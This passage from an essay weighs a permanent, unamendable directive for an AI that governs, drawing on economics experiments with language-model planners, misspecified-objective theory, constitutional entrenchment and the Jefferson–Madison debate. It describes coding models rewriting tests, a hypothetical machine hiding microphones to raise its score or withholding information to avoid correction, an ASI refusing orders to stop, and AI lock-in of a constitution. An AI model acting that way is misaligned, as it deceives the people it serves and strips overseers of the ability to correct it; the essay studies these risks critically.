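The AI Economist's score hides a choice that few people would notice in the words "equality times productivity". Zheng and colleagues define equality as

equality = 1 − [*N*/(*N* − 1)] × Gini

where *N* is the number of people. The fraction looks like a technicality. If one person out of four has everything, the Gini coefficient is only 0.75, and multiplying it by 4/3 brings equality down to exactly 0. But when this measure is multiplied by total income, the result is

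score = total income − (sum of the differences between all pairs)/(*N* − 1)

Suppose four people have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. The total is 100 and the six differences also add up to 100, so the score is 100 − 100/3, or about 66.7. If the richest person's income rises from 40 to 400, the total rises by 360, and so does each of the three differences between her and the others. A third of their combined increase is also 360, which cancels the gain and leaves the score at 66.7.

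Giving the *k*-th poorest of *N* people one more coin adds 2(*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1) to the score, as long as the order of incomes stays the same. With four people, the coin adds 2 if it goes to the poorest, and 1.33, 0.67 or 0 if it goes to the second, third or fourth poorest. Sen's formula, which lacks the extra fraction, gives the richest person a small weight. With two people, the AI Economist's score is twice the poorer one's income, so it is equivalent to maximin.

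The planner can still gain points when the richest person earns money, because it can tax her and she buys materials from the others. But if nobody else were affected, it could destroy 10 of her 40 coins without losing any points. A designer might defend allowing this, but he should make that choice knowingly.

### A rule trained on votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a program to find the rule for sharing money that would win the most votes, rather than giving it a formula for fairness.

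Four people played an online game for real money. In each of ten rounds, they could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. One player received 10 coins a round. The other three received equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each depending on the game.

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the three poor players put in both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules would divide it very differently:

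| How the rule pays people | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins they gave | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins they gave | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule rewards people for giving what they can afford. But the rich player ends the round with 7.5 coins, including the 5 she kept, and would have had 10 if she had given nothing. In the experiment, rich players were less willing to contribute under this rule when the others were poorer.

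The researchers used records of earlier games to build simulated players that imitated how people contributed and voted. The program tested rules on these players and learned which ones won the vote. New groups of people then played under the program's rule and a rival rule, and voted for one of the two. The researchers used the results to improve the simulated players.

The final rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against payment by coins given, and 54.5 per cent against payment by fraction given. It had no reliable advantage over payment by fraction given when inequality was greatest. It was a tougher version of that rule that returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. It also won 63.3 per cent of the votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

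Koster and colleagues trained a second version of the program with the same goal, but on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings and worked out how to maximise them. When incomes were unequal, this version paid most of the fund to the three poor players, which looks like a sure way to win a majority. But its model of how people behave was worse than the first version's. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and everybody suffered. Overall, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the version trained on human behaviour.

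The experiment is good evidence that a program can find a popular rule for a small game. The game had four players, who each earned £8 or less, while a country has far more people and more at stake. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a program that seeks votes may also neglect minorities, and they write that their results do not support "AI government". They want elected people to decide whether to adopt the rules such programs design.

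### Language models with a budget

A language model can start with a goal stated in ordinary words. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, set income tax for up to 100 simulated workers. The same model played the workers, each with a skill level and a short biography based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punished success.

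The planner had to maximise the workers' total utility, with more weight on those with low incomes. In one version, a worker's utility also fell if he was dissatisfied with his taxes. The planner's rates scored 93 per cent higher than current US rates, while a search based on Saez's approach found rates that scored 114 per cent higher. Llama set the taxes, decided how much the workers worked and judged whether they were satisfied, so neither figure is a forecast for real taxpayers.

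The planner's success depended heavily on its prompt, the written instructions it received. One sentence told it to try new tax rates, and another told it to settle on the best rates it had found. With both, it reached 84.9 per cent of the best known score. It reached 77.9 per cent without the sentence about trying new rates, and only 63 per cent without the one about settling on the best.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. An advocate of machine government could fairly point out that elections did not protect the minority here.

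In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models a similar choice between efficiency and equality. Each model assigned jobs, which were questions in mathematics and general knowledge, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. A recipient with more jobs counted as better off. The score was efficiency (correct answers relative to their cost) multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the job distribution.

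Most of the models favoured efficiency and gave much of the work to a few able recipients. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the models, at 30.1, and GPT-5, in its "high" setting, scored lowest, at 18.0. A simple rule, always giving the next job to whoever had received the fewest, scored 36.5, higher than any of the models. Handing out jobs at random beat 15 of the 20 models.

The score itself is somewhat suspect. A rule that gave jobs only to the most efficient recipients scored 31.2, also higher than any model's score, although it produced the most unequal distribution in the test. A government using this formula could get similar scores for two very different societies.

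The models that people rate most highly as chatbots often did badly. They tended to rely on recipients' initial ratings, even after seeing how well each recipient worked. A human employer makes the same mistake, without any self-interest, when he trusts a famous university more than the work in front of him.

Small changes to the prompt shifted the results. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one-sentence answers, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality, or offering them rewards for equality, raised fairness by an average of 0.08 but reduced efficiency. The threat had an especially large effect on Claude Sonnet 4, raising its fairness by 0.23. Appeals to fairness as a social norm or a value in itself raised the average by only 0.02 or 0.03. So whoever writes the rest of the prompt could have a good deal of influence, even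 if nobody can change the directive.

Models also have priorities when nobody gives them a formula. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four language models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. On average, the models gave pensions and older people about 15 per cent of the Spanish budget and 14 per cent of the German, whereas the real share in Europe is 40 to 45 per cent. They gave housing about four times its real share and employment about twice.

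This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The models' budgets also had to cover education, which is missing from the list of real shares, and the prompt mentioned housing shortages in both countries. Past promises explain much of the real spending on pensions, and a newcomer who ignored them might well prefer to build houses. But pensioners have planned their lives around those promises. The four models' allocations also differed. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 per cent, so under machine government a pensioner's income could depend on which company had won the contract.

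### The goods nobody mentioned

*Economic World Model* (2026) describes a language model that could test its policies in a simulated economy before choosing one. When told to increase welfare, the model raised income tax and made it more progressive. The welfare measure rose by 34 per cent by the final year, while hours worked fell by 12 per cent and national output by 11 per cent. When told to build up the pension fund, the model raised the average contribution rate from 9.4 to 17.5 per cent. The fund grew by 87 per cent, and output fell by 2.5 per cent.

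These trade-offs may be worthwhile, since people often like shorter hours. But the planner was pursuing welfare in one case and the pension fund in the other, and neither goal set a limit on how much output could be lost.

Both goals are measurable proxies for what people really want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such proxies to contracts, which never cover everything the parties care about. If a contract pays a builder for finishing by June but doesn't mention the quality of the plaster, he has a reason to rush the plastering.

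Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the problem mathematically. People in the model value several goods, but limited resources prevent the world from having unlimited amounts of all of them. A robot is given a goal that mentions only some of these goods, and it keeps changing the world to score better. They prove that if the robot eventually settles on a final state, every good left out of its goal will be at the lowest possible level, because reducing those goods frees resources for the ones the goal mentions.

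Suppose people value happiness, equality and privacy, and the machine's formula leaves out privacy. The three levels always add up to 24, so more of one means less of another. Doubling any of them is worth 1 point to people, and halving it costs 1 point. (In mathematical terms, people's total is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the three levels, and the machine's score is the same sum without privacy.)

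| Happiness | Equality | Privacy | Machine's score | People's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 11.5 | 11.5 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 11.75 | 11.75 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |

At first, everyone benefits. The machine might read bank records to find families who are too proud to ask for help, and most people would think this worth the loss of privacy. Later it might put microphones in kitchens to detect family quarrels early. Its score rises at every step, but by the fourth row people are worse off than when it started. A trial that ended at the second row would have been a complete success, and a weaker machine might never have gone further.

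Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss has no limit. Roughly, this happens if moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad for people, and if at least one omitted good can fall low enough. In the example, people lose another point each time privacy halves, while the machine's score can never reach 7.2. If privacy could not fall below 4, people would still finish with 8.6, more than they started with. The theorem also assumes that the goods compete for resources. If the machine could protect privacy without using resources it needed for other goods, it would have no reason to reduce privacy.

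The happiness score partly accounts for privacy, because people who know they have lost it become unhappy. This would probably stop the machine from installing microphones openly. But people can't be unhappy about a microphone they don't know about, so hiding it better would raise the score as much as removing it.

The designers could add privacy to the formula, but they would also have to think of friendship, silence, the survival of small languages and everything else they cared about, because the result holds for any list that leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two other remedies. The robot could keep every unmentioned good at its present level, though they admit that protecting a large and unknown set of things is hard. Or people could watch what happens and keep changing the goal, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for them to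 react. In the example, they would change the goal at the second row, which they couldn't do under a fixed directive.

### Knowing what people meant

A supporter of machine government can reply that only a very stupid machine would put microphones in kitchens. Hibbard said something similar about the smiling dolls, and the reply is stronger now than it was in 2006, because a chatbot asked whether "make people happy" includes bugging their homes will explain sensibly why not. People could even give the machine the directive in ordinary words instead of a formula, and rely on it to understand them as another person would.

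A machine can understand an intention without acting on it, just as a tax lawyer can understand the purpose of a law and still use a loophole. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot acts on its goal and has no built-in connection to what people value. Even a perfect description of their values would not change what it does unless its goal made it act on that description.

Current systems provide some evidence of this gap. Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their programs pass tests, and some models have learned to change the tests or to write code that works only on the tested cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models which cheated in this way could often recognise, when asked, that the user would not have wanted it, so a better understanding of the user's wishes would not have been enough to prevent the cheating.

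Researchers have begun to study the same behaviour with public rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a simulated society in which a model reads a regulation and the criteria for scoring the outcome, then looks for strategies that score well. When it finds a loophole, the regulation is patched and the model tries again. The model in this simulation is being regulated, whereas a governing machine would write the patches, but it could still look for loopholes in its own directive.

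The jobs experiment by Shi and colleagues may be another example, since threats changed the models' behavior more than appeals to fairness did. But the models may have treated the threats as clearer instructions, so this is only weak evidence about what motivates them.

A machine could still be moved by what people mean. Most chatbots do what their users want most of the time, and developers train them to. But training rewards answers that people approve of, and approval is also a proxy. A machine that wanted to carry out people's intentions and one that only wanted their approval would behave alike wherever people could check the results. They would behave differently in the case of the hidden microphone, where nobody would be checking.

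Even a machine that cared only about its makers' intentions would sometimes face cases about which they had none, just as Hart's lawmakers had not decided about the toy car in the park. The people who wrote "happiness and equality" may never have considered whether the richest person's last coin should count, or how much privacy a family should give up to be happier. A conscientious official with unclear instructions would ask the people who gave them what they wanted.

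## Should the directive be closed to amendment?

People who want a fixed directive see the main danger in letting anyone clarify it, because whoever explains what it means can also change what the government is for. Suppose a board of nine may amend the directive, and five members vote to replace the happiness of "people" with the happiness of "citizens in good standing". The machine would then serve fewer people, even though it governed as skilfully as before.

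Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers such a board for the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. If the board can change the AI's written constitution and makes the final decision when it is unclear, the project ultimately controls what its AI does, and the board would be the real ruler.

The usual protection is entrenchment, which places a rule beyond ordinary amendment. According to Schonberger (2009), the framers of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, wrote its "eternity clause" to prevent another slide into dictatorship under the appearance of legality. In March 1933 the German parliament had passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act got the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional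 amendment, with the communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the building.

### How Germany's eternity clause works

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity and democracy. No parliamentary majority, however large, can change these principles, but judges still have to decide what they mean.

In 1998 Germany's parliament amended the Basic Law so that police could bug the homes of people suspected of serious crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 2004, but only by reading it narrowly, so that officers had to stop listening when a conversation reached the core of someone's private life. All eight judges were applying the same unalterable promise of dignity, but two of them thought the eternity clause made the whole amendment invalid.

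The court went further in a case about the European Union's Lisbon Treaty. In *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany could join the treaty only after its parliament gained a larger part in European decisions. Article 79(3) does not list subjects on which Germany must be especially careful about giving up power, but the judges derived such a list from the principle of democracy. It includes criminal law, the army, taxes, schools and the media.

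Entrenching a text therefore gives its interpreters some of the power to amend it. German constitutional judges serve for twelve years and parliament's two chambers choose their successors, so a bad interpretation need not last. A governing machine, by contrast, would interpret its directive permanently.

Article 146 also allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution in place of the current one. The Federal Constitutional Court said that joining a European federal state would require this, but it left open whether even a new constitution could abandon dignity, freedom and equality. The eternity clause therefore restrains politicians but may not restrain the people, whereas the strict version of machine government would restrain both.

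### Equality as people understood it in 1800

Suppose Americans had fixed the directive in 1800, in the same words. The census that year counted about 5.3 million people, of whom nearly 900,000 were enslaved. Congress divided House seats among the states by counting an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one and leaving out most Native Americans, as the constitution required. A married woman's wages generally belonged to her husband. New Jersey allowed some unmarried women with property to vote, but stopped in 1807.

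Most drafters would probably have meant equality among free white men, and many would have limited the vote to property owners. A machine that followed their intentions could have given every husband his wife's pay and reported that the country was equal because all husbands were treated alike. A woman like the cleaner from the benefit office would then have had no claim of her own.

Even Bentham, an unusually radical thinker, was too cautious to publish the essay he wrote in about 1785 against punishing sex between men. England went on hanging men for such acts until 1835. A machine that learned about happiness from books published by 1800 would have missed his argument.

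Later readers can apply general wording more fairly than its authors did. American abolitionists quoted "all men are created equal" against a country whose founders had owned slaves, and a machine might likewise interpret "people" to mean everyone. But the machine would then be changing the directive by interpreting it, and those who closed the text to keep it out of anyone's control would have to trust the machine's moral judgement.

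Entrenchment could also have protected slavery. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred later amendments from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it, the Civil War began, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. If a machine had been enforcing the 1861 amendment, abolitionists could have won every argument and still had no lawful way to end slavery there.

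People today can't be sure which of their views will look bad in two centuries. Views on the treatment of animals may be among them, and a directive about "people" leaves animals out.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argues that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living": each generation may use it but has no right to burden the next. Using a French mortality table, he calculates that half the people over 21 at any time will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which limits how long a majority's decision can bind a country. He rounds this up to 19 years and concludes that every constitution and law expires then, and that to enforce it longer is "an act of force and not of right".

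People live longer now, so the same calculation would give a longer term, but still a limited one. Jefferson also considers the objection that the living are just as free if they can repeal a law. He rejects it because unequal representation, factions and bribery can block the repeal of a bad law that most people oppose. When a law expires, its supporters have to renew it, but a fixed directive would never expire and could not be repealed.

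Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790, that the idea was a great one but hardly practical. He argued that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision might create new factions, and a country that missed the deadline could have no government at all. Property would lose value as the date approached, because nobody, including the baker with the ten-year lease, would know which rights would survive.

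Madison also thought that the living owe something for improvements the dead left them. A debt taken on to repel an invader, for instance, helps people who are not yet born. If the founders of a machine government had ended poverty, perhaps their descendants would owe the founders some loyalty to that government. But Madison made this argument about debts and similar commitments, not constitutions, and he added that the burden must not exceed the benefit. Later generations could not amend a closed directive even if they found that its burden had come to exceed its benefit.

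Madison's deepest objection concerns consent. Jefferson assumes that a majority may bind everyone for 19 years, but people born into a society never agreed to majority rule either. Madison concludes that society has to infer assent from the absence of open dissent. This is a problem for Jefferson, but it does little to support a fixed directive, because Madison was defending arrangements that people could still change if enough of them objected.

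### When the enforcers no longer die

Old laws often soften because the people who enforce them die and their successors see things differently. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that AI could end this through lock-in. It uses the definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman: a feature of society is locked in at a certain moment if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards.

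The essay describes how a dominant world power might lock in a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the text and aim to enforce it, then give the AI control over police and military machines. It would store copies of the AI in several places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and perhaps drifted, it would reload the original to check them. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Madison owned more than a hundred people, which would make him a questionable authority on equality.

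Advanced AI might make a government permanent, even though past rulers who claimed permanence were always wrong. Forethought argues that those rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced rebellions, foreign rivals and new inventions. Advanced AI might remove each of these causes of change, so a period of unpredictable change could still end in a fixed order.

That is a good reason not to rely on history, but it doesn't show that the method would work. Nobody has observed an AI's goals over a century. The original copy would also face questions its makers never considered, and its answers might be consistent but not what they would have wanted.

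If the method did work, it might remove one cause of moral change. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die, and the essay asks whether the same is true of morals. It warns that rulers who could design the preferences of new people or AIs might never face a generation that disagreed with them. In Fresco's book, Corcen similarly imprints basic attitudes on embryos.

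*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers a different fixed directive, to protect liberal democracy. It argues that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat any opposition, so democracy might survive only if the ASI protected it. That protection would be reliable only if the ASI refused orders to stop, but then people could not fix a mistake in its design. The post predicts that such an immutable instruction would, by default, have severe unintended consequences.

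The post compares the problem to Asimov's laws of robotics but doesn't work through a case. Suppose a party that promises to abolish independent courts is about to win a free election. The machine could cancel the vote, let the party win but forbid it to carry out its programme, or do nothing. Each choice sacrifices part of liberal democracy, and the instruction doesn't specify which part matters most. The post also points out that locking in democracy would rule out any better form of government people might discover later.

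A commenter suggests first building an AI researcher that people can correct, then ordering it to design the uncorrectable ASI. A reply points out that this only moves the difficulty to the AI researcher, which people would have to trust.

### Who fills the gaps?

People already live with faulty texts, since almost every contract is incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law professor Gillian Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. The order looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

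Some gaps exist because nobody can think of everything, and others because careful drafting is expensive or a court could not verify what happened. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later, planning to renegotiate or let a judge decide. Those writing a permanent directive would need these options more than anyone, but they would have given up both.

The paper then gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker with an identical contract walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and would probably be ashamed. Courts and social norms have in effect added a term to her contract.

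Engineers could not simply program the right norms into a robot, because norms depend on the circumstances. If the robot is carrying boxes of urgently needed medical equipment, nobody will mind if it breaks a vase on the way, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would rather have machines learn to predict what a community would condemn, and count that condemnation against an action.

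This might be the best substitute for a court under machine government, because the views of living people would fill the gaps in the founders' text. But the worker also answers to an employer and a judge whom she does not control, while nobody could fire the governing machine. It would estimate for itself how strongly people condemned its actions, and might be able to change their opinions. Community norms can also be unjust, and they would not have freed enslaved Americans in 1800.

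Suppose the cleaner claims that the directive implies a right not to have microphones in her kitchen. The machine could refer the question to a judging program, but that program would be part of the same government. If the machine had to obey a human court's ruling instead, people would govern again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave it to later work to determine whether robots need special legal institutions to resolve ambiguities.

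### Ways to allow some change

A country could require a two-thirds majority to amend the directive. This would stop a bare majority from rewriting it, though Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 won the two-thirds majority it needed. The requirement would also let just over a third of voters keep any error that benefited them. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. The delay gives people time to recover from a panic, but a persuasive AI could also use it to win them over.

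The directive could also have an expiry date. Forethought tentatively suggests that an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, is more desirable if the first AGI project might turn into a world government. The argument is that people will design better institutions after more time to think, with help from AI. The satellite organisation Intelsat began this way, under interim agreements in 1964, and replaced them in 1973.

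But temporary arrangements can last. West Germany's founders meant the Basic Law to serve until reunification, and it is still in force. After reunification, the state of Thuringia adopted a provisional statute that was due to expire at the end of 1992. With about two weeks left and no permanent constitution ready, its parliament replaced the date with vaguer wording. The delay did no obvious harm, and the constitution followed in 1993, but a deadline is weak if the government it limits can postpone it.

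The designers would also have to decide what happened if there was no agreement on a new directive in time. If the machine shut down, a country that depended on it would face the gap in government that Madison feared, and any group able to block renewal could demand major concessions. If the machine carried on, its opponents would still have to win a repeal.

A third design would let a human council suspend the machine but not rewrite its directive. Capturing the council would then be less useful, although its members could still threaten to stop pensions or power stations. The council would also need to know when to suspend the machine. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the ability to put it into practice. A council that knew only what the machine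 told it would have mostly formal authority. The paper adds that a machine that expected people to change its goal might withhold information to prevent this.

A machine has more reason to let people stop it when it is unsure of its goal. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 70 per cent chance of improving people's lives by 10 points and a 30 per cent chance of making them worse by 20. If it acts at once, the expected gain is 1 point (7 − 6). If people can tell whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, the expected gain is 7 points, so the machine does better by letting them decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this kind of choice in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

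The result depends on people knowing something the machine doesn't, and on the machine treating its goal as something it still has to learn. If it were certain that its formula was the whole goal, it would rate any high-scoring plan as good, and a human veto would only lower its score. A fixed formula therefore removes one of the few reasons a machine might have to accept correction.

Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious design in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes mostly agreed. The instruction could stay the same while its requirements changed, so a machine started in 1800 might have concluded that better-informed people would reject slavery.

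It might also have concluded that their wishes never agreed, and so left slavery in place. Nobody could check the prediction by asking the improved people, because they don't exist. As in Hibbard's later design, the cleaner would take part only through a model of herself, and this model would describe someone wiser than she is. Yudkowsky considered adding a human "last judge", who could review the expected outcome and veto it but not change it. He later wrote that the scheme was not meant for the first advanced AI anyone built.

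The directive could also stay closed if people were free to leave. *2084*, a short story written in 2015 by the American technology investor Joe Lonsdale, describes a world where they are not. A global AI, told by its designers to promote equality and happiness, has ended most poverty. It also watches gifted people and blocks research that might disturb the political order, including space exploration. Bob, a genius who pretends to be dull to avoid being watched, finds no role for himself there.

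Bob has nowhere to go, and people who propose changing the AI's rule fall silent or disappear. He and his father seize two space stations and throw pieces of an asteroid at its computer centres. The AI offers to change only when one centre is left. The story ends while Bob is deciding whether to destroy it, and Lonsdale says he meant to leave the question open.

A right to leave might have given Bob a peaceful choice, but it requires a place the machine does not govern. It would also help Bob, who could probably find work anywhere, more than the cleaner, who might not be able to afford the journey. If those who left could build a rival AI, the machine would have a reason to stop the people most likely to build one from leaving.

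### The documents that developers write now

AI companies already write documents describing how their models should behave, and these are almost the opposite of a short, permanent directive. Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, was a list of principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a much longer text, in which it asks the model to weigh privacy, the rule of law, people's welfare and autonomy, fairness and many other things. Anthropic says that parts of the new text may later look deeply wrong and that it expects to revise them.

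OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. It ranks instructions by their source, so a company using the model can override some defaults but not OpenAI's basic rules. The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both contain prohibitions that no user can lift, but each company can still amend its own document. Anthropic's constitution also gives especially high priority to not undermining human efforts to oversee and correct AI.

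The ability to correct a model has already been useful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. The company partly blamed extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A machine whose permanent goal was approval would have had no reason to treat the flattery as a fault.

These models do not govern anyone, so the documents show how developers handle uncertainty about values, not how a state should. The companies may consult outsiders, but they decide on each revision themselves. If a country put such a model in charge and left the document with the model's developer, the developer could change the country's government by editing the document.
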